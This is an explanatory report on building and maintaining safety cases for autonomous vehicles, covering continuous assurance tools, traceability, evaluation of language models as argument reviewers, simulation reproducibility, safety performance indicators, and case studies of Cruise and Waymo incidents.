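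A firmware update can cast doubt on a lot of evidence, some of which will still be valid. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) describe software that reruns only what is necessary in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*. They tried it on an industrial valet parking system, which drives a car from a drop-off zone to a parking space. The main requirement is that a moving car must not collide with a pedestrian.

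With the Evidential Tool Bus, engineers write the argument in Datalog, a logic language whose rules state that a goal holds if smaller goals hold. In one example, a car is safe if the requirements are valid, each component is safe and the whole system is safe. For the lowest-level goals, the Evidential Tool Bus runs an outside program and stores its output as evidence. One of these programs, OpenSBT, searches simulations for scenarios in which the car behaves dangerously. The programs can run on different organisations' computers, so a supplier can contribute evidence about its own component.

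When the requirements change, the software reruns every goal that uses them directly, such as translating them into a formal specification. It reruns later goals that use the specification, such as testing the path planner, only if the specification has changed. If an engineer corrects a spelling mistake in a requirement, the specification stays the same and the planner's test results remain valid.

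The shuttle team could treat its firmware update the same way, first running the old and new firmware on the same raw data. If every image and every delay were identical, perhaps because the update only changed how the camera reports its temperature, the results that depend on the images would remain valid. If the images differed even slightly, the detector would need new tests, because a small change in an image can alter a neural network's output.

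Sorokin and colleagues describe their work as preliminary experience and do not measure how much time it saves. Engineers still have to write the rules by hand, which is manageable for a small argument but could be hard for a full safety case. An error in the rules could also leave a goal off the list of things to rerun.

### AdvoCATE and the nuclear inspection robot

NASA developed AdvoCATE, one of the best-known tools for building safety cases. According to *SafeDSE* (2026), a paper on designing safety architectures, engineers can use AdvoCATE to create arguments, fill in argument patterns from structured data, bring in results from formal methods, search arguments and check their structure. *SafeDSE* also describes Resolute, which computes evidence by analysing a model of the system's architecture.

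*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) connects AdvoCATE to PRISM, the model checker from the mail robot example. Its example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows down if the radiation passes one threshold and stops if it passes a higher one. Engineers keep a file of the properties they want to check. Each time they save it, a plugin runs PRISM and writes a new argument that opens in AdvoCATE. The argument has one claim for each property, with the formula and PRISM's result attached.

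This prevents the common mistake of rerunning an analysis and forgetting to copy the new number into the safety case. But as the paper describes it, the plugin responds to changes in the property file, so an engineer who changed only the model of the robot would also have to save the property file to update the argument.

The plugin is part of the planned Continuous Assurance Framework, in which monitors on the working robot would reopen a claim if an assumption behind it failed. Each claim would also carry an estimate of the cost of producing its evidence again. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part for use during design. Engineers still manually add the labels for later stages and the links to results from a second verification tool.

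### Requirements beside the code

Many software teams keep their requirements in a separate database, where they can easily stop matching the code. A simple alternative is to store requirements as text files next to the code. A programmer can then submit changes to both together, so a reviewer sees them side by side, and an automatic check can reject a change that leaves a requirement without its test. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes going further by making the code refer to each requirement, so that the link becomes part of the program's structure.

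NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* is a public example of traceability kept in text files. The chipmaker generates the text of its tables from files in an open format called TRLC. Each row has three parts:

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| First | An objective, requirement or recommendation from ISO 26262 |
| Second | The steps in NVIDIA's development process that address it |
| Third | An argument for why those steps are enough |

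The third column is the most useful because it gives a reviewer specific reasoning to challenge. NVIDIA requires each argument to rely only on the steps in its own row, so an author cannot fill a gap by appealing vaguely to good engineering elsewhere. Some rows also show how strongly the standard recommends a method at each of its four levels of rigour, A to D. For instance, "abCD" means the method is recommended at levels A and B and highly recommended at C and D.

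The tables cover only individual software units, and only if the team follows the process faithfully. They therefore link a standard to a way of working. A company that used the process would still need its own links from hazards to requirements, and records showing that its programmers followed the steps.

### Can language models find links and review arguments?

Large language models could save a lot of this labour, for example by recovering missing links between requirements and code. Older methods first shortlist the files that look most similar to a requirement, so they miss any relevant file outside the shortlist. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) found that this step alone limits them to 59.5% of the true links on average. A model given the whole body of code found 80.9% of the true links, but only 17.8% of the links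 it suggested were correct.

For a project with 100 true links, those averages would mean about 450 suggestions, about 370 of them wrong, with 19 true links still missing. When the researchers added more models to check the suggestions, the share of true links found fell to 71%, while the number of suggestions for people to check fell by about 30% on two of the test projects. *TraceLLM* (2026) found 60–70% of true links and concluded that people still need to oversee the process. For a safety case, a missing link is usually worse than a wrong one, because a reviewer can delete a wrong link but may never notice a missing one.

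Language models can also be used to review a finished argument. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four assurance cases, varying the instructions and repeating runs, for a total of 960 reviews. The models' scores for the same case agreed about as often as they would by chance, with results ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

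The models found real faults, including a claim about a drug pump that had no evidence. They also produced false findings. One model reported that two claims lacked support when only one did, apparently because both had the same label. All four sometimes overlooked unfinished claims, even though the diagrams marked them as unfinished. On scales from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the best model's reviews scored 1.2 for informativeness but only 2.7 for usefulness.

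Yu and colleagues could not calculate an overall error rate because there was no agreed list of the faults in each safety case. Also, one of the researchers assigned all the ratings. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are much more capable and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. A company should still measure how often they make them on its own safety cases before relying on them.

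Even experts can find it hard to judge a language model's output. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined 171 defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, that a language model had written for a car's cruise control and a particle accelerator's protection system. Two people had rated how well each defeater identified a flaw, located it and explained why it mattered. In the cruise control case, they gave the same rating to 42 of 75 explanations, or 56%. The agreement expected by chance was 57%, because both gave most explanations the top mark.

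Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to grade the defeaters instead. It scored 0.84 on a measure that combines missed and false classifications, where 1 is perfect. However, they trained it on defeaters the two people agreed on, which are probably easier to grade. The score shows how well the software imitates those judgements, but it is weak evidence that the defeaters reveal real dangers.

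In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works and found that none had shown these uses to be effective. Several studies tested whether a model could reproduce a published example, which it might have seen in training. The examples were also much smaller than real safety cases.

Graydon and Lehman argue that most of the effort in writing a safety argument goes into thinking, so automating the typing saves little. They add that nobody knows how well people review a model's arguments, a different task from writing their own. This concern applies even to good models. If a better model makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers may become less likely to catch the ones that remain, as happens with safety drivers. Graydon and Lehman also suggest comparing models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

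### Why complete links do not make a sound argument

Queries on the shuttle's graph could find every hazard linked to a requirement, every requirement to a test, and every claim to a result from the current release. The claim that the detector works throughout the ODD could still rest on the 2,000 dry summer recordings, which provide no evidence about winter.

The valet parking example has a similar gap. The published code that connects OpenSBT to the Evidential Tool Bus runs the tests, saves any dangerous scenarios it finds, and then records the claim about scenario testing as established without checking how many dangerous scenarios there were. The claim is true if it means that testing took place, but a reader who saw it beneath the goal "the system is safe" could easily think the car had passed.

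In the nuclear robot example, one property is supposed to guarantee that the robot always enters its emergency mode when radiation is critical. As printed, the formula requires only that, at some point, radiation is critical and the robot is in that mode. A robot that ignored nine critical readings and responded to the tenth would satisfy it. The plugin would correctly link the formula, PRISM's result and the claim, but it would also reproduce the mistake in the safety case each time it ran.

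Eleven of that robot's 17 properties also specify a quantity for PRISM to calculate, such as the probability of entering a forbidden zone, but no acceptable limit. Somebody has to set that limit before the result can support a claim of safety.

Graydon and Lehman write on a slide that "A Safety Argument is Not a Big Tree." A computer can check that one statement sits beneath another, but whether the lower one gives good reason to believe the upper one depends on what both statements mean and on facts about the world. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that assessment tools mostly check structure, such as whether every claim leads to evidence, and offer limited help with judging the content.

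Teams can make that judgement easier to inspect by recording a reason for each step and its reviewer's name. A query can then list unreviewed steps. For the shuttle's detector, the recorded reason might be "the recordings cover the conditions in the ODD", and a reviewer who knows that the hospital is in northern England could reject that specific statement.

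## How can a safety test be repeated and its result confirmed?

A test result does little to support a claim if nobody can obtain it again. Suppose the hospital shuttle, driving at 10 km/h in a simulation, stops 2.3 m short of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked ambulance. (All shuttle numbers in this section are illustrative.) The developers can repeat the run on the same computer to see whether the result was a fluke. An assessor can use the developers' records to reproduce it on a different computer, which also checks that the records are complete. But if the simulated brakes grip too well, neither check would reveal the error, because both use the same brake model. To confirm that the real shuttle stops, engineers need a different method, such as a track test with a dummy.

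Reproducibility is the ability to repeat a test from its records and obtain the same result within a stated tolerance. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) uses a tolerance of 1 cm for the positions of cars and pedestrians at a junction. A tolerance of 1 m would be too coarse to tell a collision from a near miss, while a trillionth of a metre would be so fine that tiny computational differences would exceed it.

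A simulator can be repeatable and still be wrong. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rolled a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 small wooden cubes, then copied the experiment in seven robot simulators. Genesis and MJX produced the same result every time. But even after the researchers matched simulated cubes to real ones as closely as possible, the positions differed by an average of 4.8 cm in Genesis and 4.0 cm in MJX. ManiSkill came closest to reality, at 2.5 cm, although copies of the scene running side by side gave different results.

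### What one test must record

A record of the ambulance test might look like this:

| Item | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Supports the claim that the shuttle stops for a person who appears 5 m ahead; run 6 of 59 |
| Software build | Driving software 3.8, with the hash of the installed file |
| Model weights | Pedestrian detector version 12, with hash |
| Map | Campus map of 14 May, with hash |
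| Scenario file | Version 5: shuttle at 10 km/h, pedestrian at 1.2 m/s |
| Simulator | Version 2.4, fixed time step of 0.05 s, camera model for firmware 4.1 |
| Random seeds | Traffic 41, sensor noise 902 |
| Hardware | Processor, graphics card and driver version; load below 75% |
| Scene as built | One ambulance and one pedestrian, both within 1 cm of their intended positions |
| Pass criteria | No contact, and at least 1 m of clearance; approved before the run |
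| Result | Pass, with 2.3 m of clearance; full log of positions, with hash |

A program generates its random choices from a number called a random seed, so reusing the seed should reproduce those choices. Recording how much clearance the system kept, as well as the verdict, is useful because a fall from 2.3 m to 1.1 m between runs would be a warning even if both runs pass.

Testers can easily forget to record the scene as built. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, does not record how many pedestrians and vehicles it successfully placed, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). A test of a crowded crossing could therefore run with few pedestrians. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) place each object in the simulator and read back its position before testing. Seven of the 23 objects they considered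 for one set of scenarios passed every earlier check but then tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road.

### Why identical runs can differ

Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. The result repeats if the order stays the same, but a graphics processor divides work among parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time. When simulated objects collide, these tiny differences can grow large, for example by changing which contact the physics engine handles first.

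Timing can also change a simulation's result. Many game engines advance the simulated world by however long the previous frame took to compute, so a busy computer takes longer steps and may calculate a different path. A fixed time step prevents this, but programs that run separately can still exchange messages at slightly different moments. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) ran an identical race-car simulation 30 times and got varying results, even without simulated sensor noise, in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*. They attributed this to message timing and to the mathematical solver in the car's controller.

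Sometimes the product itself behaves randomly. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies a robot arm whose control model turns random noise into movements. If the robot will use new random numbers in service, testing it with one fixed seed would hide variation that its users will encounter.

Chance and colleagues measured the effect of collisions and computer load on repeatability by running six CARLA scenarios 1,000 times each. In the worst case, after a vehicle hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation of an actor's position reached 59 cm. Before the collision, with the computer at no more than 75% load, the standard deviation was smaller than the width of an atom. The researchers advise engineers to consider ending a test at the first collision. A test that ends there can support a claim that the shuttle avoids people,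 but a claim about how badly a collision injures someone would need other evidence.

### How often does the verdict change?

A variation of a few centimetres matters most when it turns a pass into a failure. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each test ten times in five combinations of simulator and driving software. For the least stable requirement in each combination, between 1% and 74% of tests passed on some runs and failed on others. In one combination, 669 of 1,000 tests failed the lane-keeping requirement at least once, and all of them also passed at least once. Running each test once revealed only 240 failures.

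Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 unstable simulator tests and found only one with a glitch that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared beneath the car. The others showed erratic control or ordinary differences between runs, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others.

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 scenarios in the CARLA simulator ten times each. The number of safety violations varied between runs in 40 of them (31%). At one four-way junction, the car sometimes crossed safely and sometimes hit another car. In another scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but CARLA recorded between zero and five collisions because of a fault in the measurement.

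They found no such variation in 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. But the choice of seeds still matters in a deterministic simulator. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that repeating a MetaDrive experiment with a partly different set of seeds shifted the rate of catastrophic outcomes by about 7 to 8 percentage points.

Osikowicz and colleagues used an old version of CARLA, but the problem persists in more recent work. In November 2026, Bulat and colleagues reported that five runs of one scenario with the same seed produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision. Their warehouse simulator, Isaac Sim, gave identical results on one type of graphics processor, and they never combine results from different versions of the simulator.

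Running a test on another computer can also change its result. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce published robot scores using the official model weights, seeds and installation script. On three tasks, the reproduced and published scores differed by more than 27%. One suspected cause is small changes in lighting and shadows, to which the robots' control models are sensitive.

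### How many repeats are enough?

The zero-event reasoning for road deaths also applies to repeated runs. If a test fails with probability p on each independent run, engineers need ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

| Chance of failure per run | Chance that ten runs all pass | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
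| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 97% | 998 |

The last row resembles an early trial by Chance and colleagues, in which three of 1,000 runs strayed by roughly 10 cm or more and the rest agreed almost exactly. A trial of 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of missing an event this rare.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios, each run ten times. That should expose a generally unstable simulator, but ten runs may miss a rare failure in any one scenario. Estimating a failure rate also takes more runs than detecting a failure. Three failures in ten runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 7% to 65%. Thirty failures in 100 runs narrow that range to 21% to 40%.

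Repeating the same tests cannot replace testing more variations. Running 3,000 variations of a scenario ten times each would give the 30,000 runs needed to support the shuttle's "1 in 10,000" collision figure, but in a deterministic simulator the last nine runs of each variation would add no information.

Engineers who want to study a failure can try to make it happen more often. Valle and colleagues repeatedly removed parts of a test and used statistics to check that the same failure still occurred. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because they left out events that added irrelevant variation. This helps engineers find the cause, but a shortened test's failure rate does not show how often the failure would occur in service.

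### How selective reruns bias the evidence

Unstable tests can halt an automated release process without revealing a fault in the vehicle, according to *SensoDat* (2024). Teams are therefore tempted to rerun only the failures. Suppose the shuttle hits the pedestrian in 30% of runs, and the test system allows two more attempts after a failure. The test then fails only if all three attempts fail, so it shows a pass 97.3% of the time. If 1,000 tests each fail 10% of the time, about 100 would fail on the first attempt, but only about one would still fail after the reruns.

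Discarding unstable tests can also hide failures. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were unstable and the researchers left them out of their data set. That may be reasonable for research on choosing tests, but it would be dangerous in a safety case. If 950 shuttle scenarios always pass and 50 end in a collision half the time, the true collision rate is 2.5%, but it appears to be zero when the 50 unstable scenarios are left out.

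Engineers can also bias the result in the opposite direction by counting a test as failed whenever any of its ten runs fails. A test that fails in 10% of runs then has a 65% chance of being counted as failed. This rule is useful for finding faults, but it overstates risk.

Engineers should set the number of runs in advance and keep every result. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), for example, reports how often each verdict occurred in five runs. If engineers need to exclude runs that break the laws of physics, they should apply the same check to passes and failures. To limit the cost of repeated runs, they can use sequential testing, as *AgentAssay* (2026) does for AI software agents.

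### Tools for rebuilding a test

Several common software tools help engineers recreate a test, but each leaves something uncontrolled:

| Tool | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container, such as Docker | Packages a program with its libraries and settings | The program still depends on the computer's processor, graphics card and driver |
| Reproducible build | Produces identical program files from the same source code and tools | The program may still behave randomly |
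| Data and model versioning | Lets engineers retrieve the exact recordings, labels and weights | Somebody has to keep the old files |
| Content hash | Reveals any change to a file | A matching hash does not show that the contents are correct |
| Signed build record | Identifies the source code and build system behind a file, with a digital signature | An attacker who controls the build system could sign a false record |
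| Automated test pipeline | Runs the same steps after every change and stores the results | Automatic reruns may hide failures |
| Standard scenario format, such as OpenSCENARIO | Helps engineers run a scenario in different simulators | The simulators may model vehicles differently |

Hashes, signed build records and reproducible builds can together show that the developers tested the software that will run in the shuttle. An assessor computes the hash of the installed program and compares it with the hashes in the test record and the signed build record. If all three match, the installed program is the one that was tested, and the assessor knows which source code produced it. If the build is reproducible, the assessor can also compile that source code independently and check that it produces the same program.

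Hashes work less well for comparing results. If two runs place the shuttle a thousandth of a millimetre apart, their logs will have different hashes even though the difference doesn't matter in practice. Engineers should therefore require exact matches for the inputs and use the stated tolerance for the results.

### Replaying a road test

Nobody can repeat a road test exactly, because the people, traffic and light are never the same twice. Even on a closed track, Sagmeister and colleagues warn, tests of the same vehicle may not be comparable from one day to the next. But engineers can replay recorded sensor data through new software as often as they like. If the old detector missed a person on a trolley, they can check whether the new one detects that person in the same images.

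Replaying a recording becomes unreliable once the new software would have driven differently. Suppose the shuttle was travelling at 20 km/h in the recording, but the new software slows to 10 km/h. After two seconds at the lower speed, the shuttle would be 5.6 m behind its recorded position, but the recorded images still show the view from farther ahead. The software then bases its later decisions on images that its cameras would not have taken.

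The other road users cannot react either. A recorded cyclist following 5 m behind would ride into the slower shuttle, although a real cyclist would probably have braked. The replay can also hide a danger. If a pedestrian stepped back because the old software sounded the horn, the recorded pedestrian will step back even if the new software does not sound it.

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by replaying only the data that the part under test cannot influence. Sagmeister and colleagues gave their controller the planned path recorded during a real race, but let a simulated car respond to its commands. They could then compare how closely the simulated and real cars followed the same path. For the shuttle, engineers could replay images to the detector and disregard everything after the new software first gives a driving command that differs from the recorded one.

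To test what happens after that point, they have to rebuild the scene in a simulator that can generate new camera views, and add models of how people react. Bulat and colleagues say that simulators that produce realistic views with neural networks still require too much computation for the many repeated runs needed, and that checking the geometry of such scenes remains an open problem. The models of people also need evidence, because a simulated cyclist who always brakes in time would make almost any sudden stop by the shuttle look safe.

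## What happens to the case when the system changes or events contradict it?

Repeatable tests can show that a claim was well supported at launch. Afterwards, the software changes, the hospital moves its ambulance bays, and things happen that nobody tested for. The developers then have to notice when a claim is no longer true and decide how to protect people until they have dealt with the cause. All hospital shuttle numbers in this section are illustrative.

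### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires developers to attach safety performance indicators (SPIs) to their claims. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain how these work. An SPI compares a measured quantity with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means that the claim is false. One of the shuttle's SPIs might look like this:

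| Part | Shuttle example (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle notices people early enough to slow down gently |
| Measure | Hard braking (2.5 m/s² or more) with a person within 10 m, per 1,000 km |
| Threshold | 2, counted over each 5,000 km |
| Reason for the threshold | The rate in the driverless trial was 1 |
| Action if crossed | Limit the shuttle to 10 km/h until engineers find the cause |

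The distance over which hard braking is counted matters as much as the threshold. The four shuttles cover 5,000 km in about 15 days. At the trial's rate, they would brake hard five times on average over that distance, and would exceed ten by chance about once every three years. If the true rate tripled, the SPI would have an 88% chance of detecting the rise in the next 5,000 km. Counting over 1,000 km would give a 58% chance of detecting the same rise within three days, but would also produce about ten false alarms a year, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

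A claim can be false even when its SPI stays below the threshold. If the detector misses a person completely, the shuttle doesn't brake, so the hard-braking figure stays low. The developers need another measure to catch these misses, such as how often short-range sensors find someone within a metre of the moving shuttle.

Hard braking is a leading indicator because it can give warning before anyone gets hurt. Injuries are a lagging indicator, and UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. Injuries can be too rare to give timely evidence. At its limit of one serious injury per 10 million km, the shuttle fleet would seriously injure someone about once every 83 years. Leading indicators can also be misleading, so the standard highly recommends checking their predictions against what later happens.

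Developers also have to act when an SPI crosses its threshold. Ratiu and colleagues divide this into collecting the violations, finding the root cause of each, and responding. The response might be to lower the speed, shrink the operating area or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. Engineers may then have to correct the software or its training data, and revise the safety case. How quickly they must do this depends on how much the risk has risen and how many vehicles are on the road.

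Ratiu and colleagues also list reasons this approach could fail. A safety case may contain too many claims to monitor, and the response may come too late. They propose "meta-SPIs", which check the other SPIs. If the shuttle injures someone and none of the lower-level SPIs has crossed its threshold, the developers were measuring the wrong things. This check is sensible, but it detects the gap only after the injury.

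The developer chooses the thresholds, which is a weakness if the same company benefits from keeping its vehicles on the road. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes a similar point about UL 4600 as a whole, noting that the standard leaves whoever writes a safety case to define what "safe" means. A company that raises a threshold after crossing it should at least have to explain why the old one was wrong.

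### When to review the case, and how to limit the damage

A threshold is only one reason to reopen a safety case:

| Trigger | Shuttle example (illustrative) | Claim or assumption to recheck first |
|---|---|---|
| New software or parts | The camera firmware update | The detector meets its requirement |
| A wider operational design domain (ODD) | Evening service | The detector works at dusk |
| A change in the surroundings | A children's clinic opens beside the route | Children make up 3% of the people on campus |
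| An SPI crosses its threshold | Hard braking rises to three per 1,000 km | The shuttle notices people early enough |
| An accident elsewhere | Another company's vehicle drags a pedestrian | The shuttle stays still after hitting someone |

UL 4600 also requires developers to link SPI data to the configuration that produced them. Suppose one of the four shuttles receives new firmware and starts braking hard four times per 1,000 km, while the others stay at one. The fleet average is 1.75, below the threshold of 2, although the updated shuttle is at twice that threshold.

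Many companies release new software to a few vehicles first. Suppose a release makes a dangerous mistake once per 50,000 km, and the company needs five days after the first mistake to withdraw it. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 300 km a day would make about 30 more mistakes in those five days, while ten taxis would make an average of 0.3. But ten taxis would take an average of 17 days to make the first mistake, so a company that waits only two days before expanding the release has an 11% chance of seeing the problem in that time.

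If an update is faulty, the company may be able to roll back to the previous version. That version already has a safety case, but the case holds only if everything else is unchanged. If a hospital has since fitted new cameras, for example, the rollback produces a combination that nobody has tested. The old version may also contain a security flaw that the update fixed. The developers should therefore test the rollback before they release the update.

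Narrowing the ODD can be quicker than a correction or a rollback. In 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced a recall because Waymo's cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, while its engineers were still working on the software. Another recall that year concerned cars that might enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA reported that Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the meantime.

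A restriction reduces risk only while it is in force. By November, Waymo had resumed driving on California's freeways, and three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Whatever evidence Waymo used to justify its return was not strong enough. The state barred the company from freeways from 11 November because such incursions had recurred despite corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This was Waymo's second such halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets. On 30 November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once over closed freeway lanes and once over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo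 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### Dynamic safety cases

People usually decide when to update a safety case, but in a dynamic safety case, software updates part of the argument while the system runs. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) combines earlier work on this idea with formal verification. Its method, ENTRUST, is for systems that change their own settings when conditions change.

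Before deployment, engineers verify the software that will choose the system's settings, and generate an assurance case with gaps for the settings that nobody can choose in advance. Whenever conditions change, the system checks the possible settings against its requirements, selects one, and adds the result to the case.

One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that must take at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 m and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors over that distance. Suppose it travels at 2 m/s with a sensor that takes five measurements a second, 90% of them accurate, at 3 joules each. It covers 10 m in five seconds, taking 25 measurements, about 22.5 of them accurate, and using 75 joules. If the sensor slows to four measurements a second, the vehicle gets only 18 accurate ones, too few to meet the requirement. Slowing the vehicle to 1.6 m/s brings the number back to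 22.5, and the new calculation becomes the evidence for the new speed. If the vehicle cannot find suitable settings within two seconds, it has to stop.

This works because the software can calculate the effect of each setting. No such calculation can predict whether the hospital shuttle will recognise a porter pulling a bed. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the requirements and the underlying vehicle are correct, so any mistake in either would carry over into the updated case.

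Later tools have mostly monitored assumptions instead. The ACCESS method checked an underwater vehicle's obstacle readings during a simulation, and the framework planned for the nuclear inspection robot would reopen a claim when an assumption failed. For road vehicles, safety performance indicators (SPIs) serve a similar purpose more slowly, and people decide what each violation means. The delay has an advantage, because a case that updates automatically could incorporate a bad argument before anyone had read it.

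### Cruise, October 2023

An underwater vehicle can often wait safely where it stops, but a road vehicle may need to clear the lane, and Cruise's taxi caused serious harm during such a maneuver. Neither Cruise nor Waymo has published its full safety case, so the accounts below of which claims failed are inferences from public records.

In the San Francisco crash on 2 October 2023, the taxi dragged the trapped pedestrian about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and explained in its report that the taxi had moved instead of staying still because its software mistook the impact for a side collision.

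The failed claim was probably that the car would move to a safe position after a collision. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, but not when somebody may be under the car. Ordinary driving was unlikely to expose this flaw. Cruise estimated that, without a correction, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 5 million miles would have a 5% to 39% chance of having one.

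Engineers could have staged the situation with a dummy, but only if they had considered in their hazard analysis where a person might be after the impact. The engineering firm Exponent later found that one of the taxi's cameras had captured the pedestrian's legs, but the software had not correctly identified or tracked them. A test with a dummy under the car might have exposed that problem too.

Cruise's staff soon learned about the dragging from the car's video but did not clearly explain it when they met regulators the next day. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that its vehicles were dangerous and that the company had misrepresented safety information. A safety case also depends on claims about the company, including that it investigates accidents and reports them honestly, and a software update could not repair that part of the argument.

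Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay still after a similar collision, and resumed supervised driving in other states in 2024. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service that December. Cruise never resumed driverless service, so California did not have to decide whether the evidence for the software change was good enough.

### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed and then drove past.

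Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the feature could make a car waiting for a school bus drive on because the software had classified the car as being in the bus's way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

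The failed claim was presumably that the car remains stopped until the bus turns off its lights and retracts its stop arm. Simulation could probably have shown the fault if the test ran for as long as a real bus stays at the kerb. A test that ended when the car first stopped would have passed the faulty version. Gradual release did not reveal the fault in time, since most of the fleet had the software by mid-September, before the first known event on 22 September.

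Waymo found that event through its own monitoring, and in October a rise in the rate of such events led its engineers to the cause. An SPI is meant to enable this kind of detection. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a correction but did not finish installing it until 17 November, 56 days after the first event. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 16 million miles in those 56 days.

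The Austin school district could count violations independently because cameras on its buses record passing vehicles. In a letter in NHTSA's files, the district counted 19 violations, including five after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may not yet have received the update, in which case Waymo's assurance was premature.

Waymo did not suspend its service while it worked on the fault. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the correction but gives no results. The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, and on 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether Waymo had complied. A Waymo car was driving at that time of day on 12 January 2026, when it passed another bus in Austin at 7:55 am.

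That incident had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, the car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The software correction may have worked as intended, but the claim about school buses also depended on the remote assistants. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers did not set a high standard here. Waymo's safety board had considered human drivers' record with school buses in December and still decided to issue the recall.

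In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. NHTSA said most of the incidents took place after Waymo reported finishing the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Both statements can be true. Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025, and at that rate it would have received more than 30 in 20 weeks of school. Having none is good evidence of improvement if enforcement stayed the same. But citations undercount violations, and the first known event did not lead to a citation.

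### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests for confirmation came so fast that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions.

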